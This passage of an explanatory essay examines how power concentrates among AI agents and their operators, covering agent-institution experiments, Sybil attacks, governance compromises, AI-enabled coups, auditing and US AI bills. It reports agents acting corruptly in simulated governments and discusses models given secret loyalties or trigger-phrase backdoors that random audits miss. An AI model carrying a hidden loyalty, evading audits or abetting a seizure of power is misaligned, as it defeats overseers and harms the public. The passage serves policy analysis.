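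The results show how these models use authority when told to maximise their own payoff, so they aren't evidence that the models would exploit others without that instruction. Sol also never ran a society of its own. Groups led by Sol might have broken up faster, or their members might have learned to avoid them.

### Review that helps and review that stalls

A system can also be open to challenge without anyone leaving. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026), some agents could reject other agents' work. The study turned seven historical institutions into rules for groups of AI agents and tested each institution with three models that newer models have since surpassed. The table gives average percentage scores on 23 office tasks, such as managing a calendar or drafting an email.

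| Institution | How agents divide the work | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One agent does everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain of specialists, with a monitor | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet party-state | Chain of specialists | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Longer chain of specialists | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | One reviewer can send plans back | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
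| US federal | Five reviewers can each end the task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Teams work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven voters decide by majority | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

The gap between the best and worst of the seven institutions was 45 points with MiniMax, 59 with Kimi and 61 with Gemini. Each model had a different best institution. The Tang rules ranked first with MiniMax and last with Gemini.

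Review works well when agents can satisfy the reviewer. If a reviewer approves each new draft with 80% probability, a plan needs 1.25 drafts on average. At 5%, it needs 20, and the group may run out of time before starting the work. This is roughly what happened to the Tang rules with Kimi. The reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without approval. The group scored about the same as a single agent but used about 22 times as much text. With MiniMax, the same rules took only about 6 steps per task and produced no complete failures.

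The US federal rules avoided endless revision because any rejection ended the task. But if five reviewers each approve good work 90% of the time, only 59% of it gets past all five. Fei and colleagues' software includes an optional rule that forces approval after a set number of rejections. This keeps the system moving but lets some poor work through.

Repeated rejection doesn't explain every failure. With Gemini, the Tang rules averaged fewer than 6 steps and still scored zero on 15 tasks. On a harder set of 104 tasks, the gaps between institutions shrank to 8–12 points, and the simple chains did best. Each combination had only one full run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

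These scores measure only how well the agents did their tasks. A group could score highly while one member took most of the credit or steered the work to its allies. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave agents government posts in simulated systems labelled communist, socialist and US federal, and used an AI judge to search the transcripts for misconduct. The labels stand for simplified sets of rules, not real countries. In the "socialist" system, authority was spread out and oversight was collective.

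Severe corruption was rarest in the "socialist" system with four of the six models. With GPT-5 mini, the judge found it in 10% of "socialist" runs, 17% of "federal" runs and 50% of "communist" runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 0%, 40% and 10%, so whether the "federal" or "communist" system was worse depended on the model. The small model Qwen3.5-4B was severely corrupt in every run under all three systems. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm the rules, but that explanation seems doubtful because Qwen3.5-4B is much less capable than Claude. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about ten runs for each pairing of model and system.

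### When a new name costs nothing

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' agents kept the same identity throughout, but in many open systems an agent that has cheated can return under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how this harms everyone else.

In the model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, it gains 2 and the other loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. In every round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them. When names are permanent, players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated, and nearly everyone then behaves well. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat in every round and return each time as an apparent newcomer.

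Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". Established players are allowed to cheat newcomers, who must cooperate anyway until they have a record of their own. Changing names then brings no advantage, because it means paying again. But honest newcomers pay as well. If a fraction *a* of players leaves each round, the average gain falls from 1 to

*1 − a / (2 − a)*

The loss is about 1% with 2% turnover, about 5% with 10% turnover, and about 11% with 20% turnover. Suspicion of newcomers therefore causes greater losses in a market full of short-lived agents than in a group whose members stay for years.

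A gentler rule, distrusting newcomers only when someone cheated in the previous round, fails because honest players sometimes make mistakes. If 500 players each make a mistake once in a hundred rounds, at least one of them does so in more than 99% of rounds, so newcomers would almost always meet distrust. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than requiring dues from newcomers. An established player must have better prospects than a newcomer, or it would gain by cheating and starting again as one. The least wasteful way to create this difference is to transfer something from newcomers to established players.

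The risk that cheats will return as newcomers limits how generous a system can be to new entrants. A lottery that gives them tasks before they have a record helps able challengers to rise, but it also gives returning cheats another chance. An entry fee can deter cheating, but if poor players value money a hundred times as much as rich ones, a fee high enough to deter the rich will keep the poor out.

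Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community. An intermediary checks who the person is and then signs an identifier it can't see, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Others can then trust that the holder has no second identifier of this kind, without learning the holder's real name. Newcomers no longer need to accept worse treatment until they earn trust, because a cheater can't replace its identifier.

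### One operator posing as many agents

An operator can also use many identities at once, which researchers call a Sybil attack. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a malicious agent controls identities A, B, C and D, and uses A, B and C to report good experiences with D. The same attack works wherever a system counts agents, as in a vote.

Systems open to AI agents already have very lopsided ownership. Security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an average of 88 each. Owning many agents is not an attack in itself, and many of them may do nothing. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites a study in which only 12% of some 770,000 registered agents were active. Still, a vote among Moltbook's agents would be a poor measure of how many separate parties supported a proposal.

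Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. This is a problem for an open system meant to have no ruler, since whoever certifies identities can also keep rivals out. *Identity Amortization* (2026) describes several defences that need no certifier and rely instead on who trusts whom. False identities can vouch for each other freely, but they usually have few links to honest members, so a cluster with few outside links looks suspicious.

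Some systems check that each human member's account belongs to a different living person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for AI agents, which have no body to check and cost almost nothing to copy, and that no current standard can guarantee AI voters are distinct. A system can instead count the operators rather than the agents. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a verified legal entity, which would make new identities more expensive and give others someone to hold responsible. Newcomers without a legal entity would then have to find a sponsor or stay out.

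### What each compromise gives up

Designers have several ways to keep a system open while slowing the changes most likely to damage it, but each allows one kind of failure in order to prevent another.

| Compromise | What it prevents | Failure it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | Newcomers who cheat and disappear | Honest newcomers rise slowly, and patient cheats get through |
| Slow exit | Culprits who leave before judgment | Honest members can't leave quickly either |
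| Staggered terms | Capture of a whole council at one election | Voters need several elections to replace a bad council |
| High thresholds for basic rules | Rash changes by a narrow majority | A minority can preserve a bad rule |
| Emergency powers that expire | Temporary powers that become permanent | The power may lapse while the danger continues |

*Deliberative Curation* proposes probation for new agents, which start with the lowest voting weight and gain more only after established agents have judged their contributions good. This limits the influence of each identity but not of an operator who creates many. If ten established agents have a weight of 1 each and newcomers have 0.05 each, 201 newcomers can outvote them. To address this, the paper recommends charging operators for registration and limiting how fast they can create identities. An operator limited to one new agent a month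 would need almost 17 years to add 201.

Fast exit helps exploited delegates, but also agents guilty of misconduct. The computers that run Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many parties maintain jointly), put down a deposit that they can lose for misconduct. Ethereum Improvement Proposals explains that these computers must queue to leave, so that a malicious one can't withdraw immediately. *Optimizing exit queues for proof-of-stake blockchains* notes that slower exits make joining less attractive. D'Amato and Elowsson (2025), in *EIP-8061*, propose roughly quadrupling the speed of exit in exchange for a security period of about seven days, half the current length. For the ten agents, a good rule might let members leave an allocator at once but hold the allocator's own deposit until others have checked its log.

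*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* governs a group of blockchains through votes weighted by digital tokens. An operator gains nothing by splitting its tokens among many names, but wealthy members have more votes. In an emergency, a council of twelve can change the software without delay if nine members agree, but it must later publish a report explaining why. Terms are staggered, with elections for six of the twelve seats each year. A faction that wins all six is still three short of control and has to win again the following year. But it can already block the council, since any four members can prevent nine from agreeing. The constitution therefore recommends that no single organisation have more than three members on the council.

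Changes to Arbitrum's basic rules need only a simple majority, like other decisions, but they require a higher turnout and take at least 42 days instead of 27. Part of the delay gives objectors time to withdraw their money before a change takes effect, which makes their threat to leave more credible. However, a high turnout requirement may let opponents defeat a proposal by not voting. Thresholds also protect little if few people can vote. In *AgentCity*, a majority of a five-person team, or three people, can change any constitutional setting.

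A high voting threshold can protect either the system or its ruler, depending on which decision it applies to. Requiring eight of the ten votes to remove the allocator protects the allocator, while requiring eight to increase its powers but only six to replace it protects the system.

**Expiring powers.** ENS DAO, which manages a naming system for Ethereum, created a council of eight in which any four members can cancel a malicious proposal. The council can't propose anything itself, and after two years anyone may permanently switch off its power. As that deadline approached in 2026, ENS DAO's members had to reconsider who should hold this power. According to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council*, a co-founder blocked a plan to renew the council and then proposed a newly elected one. On 20 July, four days before the old mandate expired, ENS (2026) announced that members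 had approved the new council. The power to cancel proposals passed to new holders, but the system came close to losing this protection, and one influential member had a large say in the outcome.

An expiry date achieves little if renewal becomes routine. *Permanent Emergency* recounts how regular extensions have kept Israel in a formal state of emergency since 1948. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who argued for constitutional limits on emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), has proposed raising the vote required for successive renewals. His HuffPost version would let a president declare an emergency for 60 days. The first extension would need a majority of both houses of Congress, the second 60%, the third 70%, and all later ones 80%. Among the ten agents, five opponents could block the first extension and three could block the fourth.

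Under this rule, a minority may end an emergency too soon. Emergency powers can also escape the rule by becoming ordinary law. France made emergency measures permanent this way, which left no special powers to renew. To prevent this, the agents would have to require as many votes to give the allocator a power permanently as to extend it in an emergency.

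## Whether checks on agents reach the people who run them

The ten agents could follow every rule described so far and still all work for one company. They might hold 100 hours each, take turns as allocator, publish their logs and judge one another's conduct. Power would be evenly spread among the agents, but the company operating them would hold all of it, even with a new allocator every month.

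### Counting by operator

Checks also weaken when one operator owns several agents. Suppose a forum fines the allocator 90 hours and divides them equally among the other nine agents. A panel of three agents, drawn at random from those nine, decides each case by majority vote. An operator that runs the allocator and several other agents gets part of the fine back, and its agents may hold a majority on the panel. The table assumes that the largest operator runs the allocator.

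| Who runs the ten agents | Sum of squared shares, by operator | What a 90-hour fine costs the allocator's operator | Chance that this operator controls the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten operators, one agent each | 1,000 | 90 hours | 0% |
| Five operators, two agents each | 2,000 | 80 hours | 0% |
| One with four agents, six with one each | 2,200 | 60 hours | 23% |
| One with six agents, four with one each | 4,000 | 40 hours | 60% |
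| One with all ten | 10,000 | 0 hours | 100% |

Every row scores 1,000 when counted by agent. The agents could correct the rules by barring an accused operator's other agents from the panel and from any share of the fine. This works as long as other operators are left to judge. The last row has no other operators, so only someone outside the system can check the operator.

Counting operators may still miss who holds power over the agents. Ten companies might each run one agent but rent the same model from one developer. If the developer can retrain the model or cut off the service, it has power over all ten agents. A designer therefore has to ask both whose name is on the account and who can change an agent's behaviour or switch it off.

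### Orders that nobody refuses

Rulers have always depended on soldiers who can disobey, officials who can delay and workers who can strike. 80,000 Hours argues that AI may end this dependence by letting a small group do what once took a large human workforce. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million.

Suppose an illegal order needs ten people to carry it out, each has a one-in-five chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the order succeeds only 11% of the time. Ten copies of one AI model will tend to decide alike, so if the model has the same one-in-five chance of refusing, the order succeeds about 80% of the time. If the operator has trained the model to obey, the order always succeeds.

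Past coups suggest that human refusal is a weaker safeguard than this example implies. 80,000 Hours lists successful coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey and ten in Ghana. Such small forces can win if everyone else stays out of the way because they fear bloodshed or are confused about what is happening. As with the vote to remove the allocator, each potential opponent waits to see what the others will do. An automated army under a single command would have no bystanders who might decide to resist.

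People would also lose economic leverage. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy workers produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would largely disappear, and a strike by people whose work nobody needed would achieve little.

80,000 Hours describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI systems for a coup. A government might train them to obey an official instead of the law, an attacker might hack many at once, or someone might give them a secret loyalty during training. Even a careful count of agents by operator would miss a secret loyalty, because agents registered to six operators could all serve a seventh. Such loyalties could also spread if disloyal systems helped build the next generation. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes these as basic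 and easy to detect.

Power may stay more dispersed than this, because AI progress could slow or competitors could catch up with the leader. People who want to seize power may also hesitate to rely on AI systems that might turn on them. More reliable AI would remove that deterrent, so making agents more obedient could make a seizure of power more likely.

### Agents that can refuse

Some researchers hope to build refusal into AI agents. One idea is to give agents different loyalties, so that those working for a legislature or a court could block those working for a head of state. Another is to train agents to put the law above their operator's orders.

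Different loyalties help only if the operator can't choose which agents to ask. Suppose an order needs the approval of three agents, each with an independent one-in-five chance of refusing. At least one will refuse 49% of the time, compared with about 20% for three copies of one agent. But if the operator can replace any agent that refuses, it will find three willing agents after asking fewer than four on average. The operator can also delete an agent along with its memory, so an agent that refuses may not remain as a witness the way a soldier would. For refusal to matter, someone outside the operator's control must learn of it, and the operator must be unable to replace the agent that refused.

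Agents that follow the law don't need rival masters, but they restrain the people who run them only as far as the law does. A ruler who controls the legislature can change the law first, much as France made emergency measures permanent. Such an agent would also carry out a lawful but cruel order that a soldier might refuse out of conscience. It could be deceived about the facts, for example by a forged court order. And whoever controls the model's weights can retrain it without the legal constraint.

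There is little evidence on how well such training would work. In the simulated market, a written ban on collusion barely changed the firms' behaviour, which suggests instructions alone are not enough. Training may have a deeper effect, but that experiment didn't test it. 80,000 Hours recommends combining law-following AI with audits for secret loyalties and tighter security inside AI companies, so that nobody can tamper with a model unnoticed.

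An agent that can refuse its operator has some power of its own, and so does whoever decides when it should refuse. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, whose author works on AI safety, argues that no single company, government or AI should be in charge. It says developers should train guardrails into a model, but that the model's good character can never replace the democratic process. If so, refusal by agents can supplement outside checks on operators but can't replace them.

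### Liability and outside evaluators

In early December 2026, the US Congress had three main proposals for regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who evaluates the models | Main difference from the others |
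|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and liability |
| MONITOR Act | New bill in the Senate | Independent organisations | Approval needed before a model's release |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July, since revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of these bills is law. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their draft text on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to releases carried by Targeted News Service. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version. Earlier AI bills had also stalled. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none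 of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

**Liability.** The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping some tests, but this creates a 5% chance that its agent will do $300 million of damage to others. The expected damage is $15 million, so the company will run the tests if it has to pay for the damage and skip them if it doesn't. But if the company is worth only $150 million, its expected loss is only $7.5 million, so it will skip the tests even if it is liable. Liability therefore works poorly for disasters that cost more than the company is worth.

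A rule about unintended actions also does not cover agents that do exactly what their operator wants. Other laws forbid fraud and coups, but a company or official that seized power with obedient agents might no longer have to answer to any court, so someone would have to stop the seizure beforehand.

Testing models inside the company has a better chance of reaching the people who run agents. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. A check that begins at release would come too late, because an operator can gain power from a model it never sells. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them.

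The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would slow a leading company that was pulling further ahead of its rivals, and it could keep people inside the company who are able to refuse orders or report them. Those people need somewhere to report to, but in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July version of that bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

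The July version of the bill would have licensed competing organisations to verify companies' safety work. Fathom, which supports the bill, praises it for letting the government revoke a licence if a verifier's work proves inadequate. That threat matters if developers can choose their own verifier. A verifier that gains $20 million of business by being lenient, and would lose a licence worth $100 million if caught, will be lenient unless the government catches it more than a fifth of the time.

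The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. In the earlier example of uneven growth, an agent with a 34% share took only 15 months to outweigh all the others combined. Nobody knows whether a real AI company could outgrow its competitors that fast, but if one did, the main checks would start after it had become hard to restrain.

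**Commitments without penalties.** The White House commitment of September 2026 carries no public sanctions, so a company that broke it would risk little more than its reputation and the government's goodwill. In a letter to the Senate that month, ARI (2026) and other organisations objected that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits and binding standards written by the government. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies are promising, but that only a law can require every company to have them.

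The White House's SI Force has since gone further and given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An outside auditor can find problems that a company's own staff would miss or hide. But an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be less thorough.

### Disclosure and audits

Disclosure is the check most developed in law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California passed its law, SB 53, in 2025. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements it will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

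The most useful disclosures for checking operators concern what they do with their models. 80,000 Hours wants companies to reveal their models' capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the instructions the models are trained to follow. A published safety framework is less informative because it shows only what a company has promised. In its letter, ARI complained that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether AI companies were keeping their safety commitments.

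A company won't disclose a secret loyalty, so an auditor has to find it. Suppose a disloyal model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 situations. An auditor who tries 1,000 random situations has about a 10% chance of seeing this, and needs about 30,000 to reach 95%. If the model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, random tests will practically never reveal it. Auditors would have a better chance if they could also inspect the training data and the model's internal workings. 80,000 Hours warns that companies may not give auditors enough access, and that a company far ahead of everyone else might have models too sophisticated for outsiders' tools.

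The methods for such audits are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's published plan for federal rules and found that the plan's most important requirements, including outside audits and comparable transparency reports, relied on methods that didn't yet exist in June 2026. Any law that relied on these methods would have the same problem. Until the methods improve, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty, and a legislature might wrongly treat it as proof.

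80,000 Hours suggests giving trusted bodies, such as auditors and Congress, access to AI capabilities that are too dangerous to release widely. An auditor with a model as capable as the company's own would be less likely to miss what the company had hidden.

### Leaving one operator for another

Upward mobility among operators depends on whether users can switch and whether newcomers can compete. Both may be difficult in the market for personal AI agents, which book travel, shop and handle messages for their users. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) summarises the Open Markets Institute report *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released such agents since mid-2026. Each company hopes people will use its agent for most of what they now do through dozens of apps and websites.

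A company that dominated this market could charge shops high commissions, favour advertisers or set prices according to each user's personal data. It would also influence what news people saw. Colville expects commercial pressure to push a dominant company towards these practices, and thinks the largest technology companies have a head start because they can build agents into products that people already use. Colville's survey lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft.

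The market isn't yet a monopoly. A market of six equal companies would score 1,667 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of market shares. That is slightly below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Real shares are unlikely to be equal, though, which would raise the score, and these agents are too new for anyone to know how hard it will be for users to switch.

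As with a bid for the allocator's post, the effort of switching determines how badly a provider can treat users before they have reason to leave. If a user needs 20 hours to set up a new agent and would keep it for 40 months, the old provider can waste up to half an hour of the user's time each month before switching would save time. If data portability, the right to take one's data elsewhere, cuts the setup time to 2 hours, that limit falls to 3 minutes a month.

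Portability doesn't help users much if the new agent works badly with their email, calendar or phone, so they also need interoperability, which lets products from different companies work together. Even both together may not protect shops. If each customer uses only one agent, a shop can reach that customer only through the agent's provider, which can charge the shop a high commission even if customers can switch easily.

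**The limits of open standards.** Interoperability has partly failed to keep power over email dispersed. Anyone can run a mail server that exchanges messages with all the others, but Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* explains that measures against junk mail have made this so burdensome that most incentives favour using a large provider. If a large provider rejects a small server's mail, its operator has little recourse. Services that block unfamiliar AI agents to prevent fraud could put small operators in the same position.

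A chat standard called XMPP failed in a different way. It allowed users of different services to talk to each other, but many of the largest services that adopted it chose to let their users talk only to others on the same service. Nottingham concludes that open standards may be necessary to avoid centralisation but aren't sufficient, because centralisation often has commercial causes. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's standards, discussed the document widely, but the document presents Nottingham's own view rather than a consensus.

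The law can require interoperability, which standards alone only permit. Nottingham sees promise in such mandates, provided that technical experts help to write the standards behind them. Standards should be complete enough that users can change providers without losing functions, but simple enough that several companies can afford to implement them. Any intermediary that passes messages between two parties should be able to see only what the task requires, so a personal agent that buys train tickets would have no access to its user's medical messages.

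Easy switching spreads users among existing operators, but a new operator also needs a competitive model and the computing power to train it. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that training xAI's Grok 4 cost about $480 million. *All Watched Over* contrasts today's AI systems, which are becoming larger and more expensive, with the computers of the 1970s, which became small and cheap enough for hobbyists to build their own. Newcomers can offer a product by renting a leading company's model, but they then depend on a competitor that can raise its price or cut them off.

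80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no one country controls computing power. Forethought proposes requiring a leading project to sell its model weights, which would go further because buyers could keep using the model even if the seller no longer wanted to sell. Neither measure would help much if a few customers bought all the capacity, so a designer would also have to count shares by operator here.

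### What checks on operators could cost

A regulator that can block a company's model could use that power to delay a critic's model, approve a supporter's, or demand loyal systems in return for approval. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight could make it harder for companies to seize power but easier for officials. The risk is particularly high when one cabinet member holds an emergency power, though *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process alongside strong oversight.

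Several regulators are harder to capture than one. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could still restrain a company that the federal government favoured. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, objects that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and wants one federal law to replace them. Choosing between one federal law and many state laws is another case of the earlier choice between an efficient centre and a robust network.

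Companies also try to shape the rules that will bind them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to block than they were under existing law. Lawmakers need companies' technical knowledge, but they can get some of it from people who don't work for those companies.

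The cost of complying with rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. A $10 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with this by making duties depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Computing power or the capability of a company's models would be a better measure of size than the number of employees, which would miss a company with 20 people and a million AI agents.

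Giving more organisations access to a dangerous model can make a catastrophe more likely even as it disperses power. Suppose each organisation with full access has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a disaster, through malice or poor security. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 0.5% with five such organisations and 63% with 1,000. This is a strong argument against giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities, but not against having five operators instead of one.

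*All Watched Over* points out that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies in McCarthy's time and terrorists in Edward Snowden's, to justify taking away people's freedom. It argues that neither threat justified the loss of liberty. But a single engineered pandemic could do far more harm than those spies did, so the comparison doesn't settle how widely to share models that could help someone make one. 80,000 Hours would share capabilities widely when this is safe and with several trusted bodies when it isn't. Whoever chose those bodies would have considerable power, which is a reason to let more than one authority choose.

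Even well-designed safeguards may not last, because people in authority can remove any that become inconvenient. A safeguard is more likely to last if removing it requires the consent of others who have power of their own. If one company runs all ten agents, it can quickly delete the rule against diverting hours. If three companies each own a third of the computers and keep their own copy of the log, none can delete the rule without at least one other noticing, and the other two together can refuse to run the new version.
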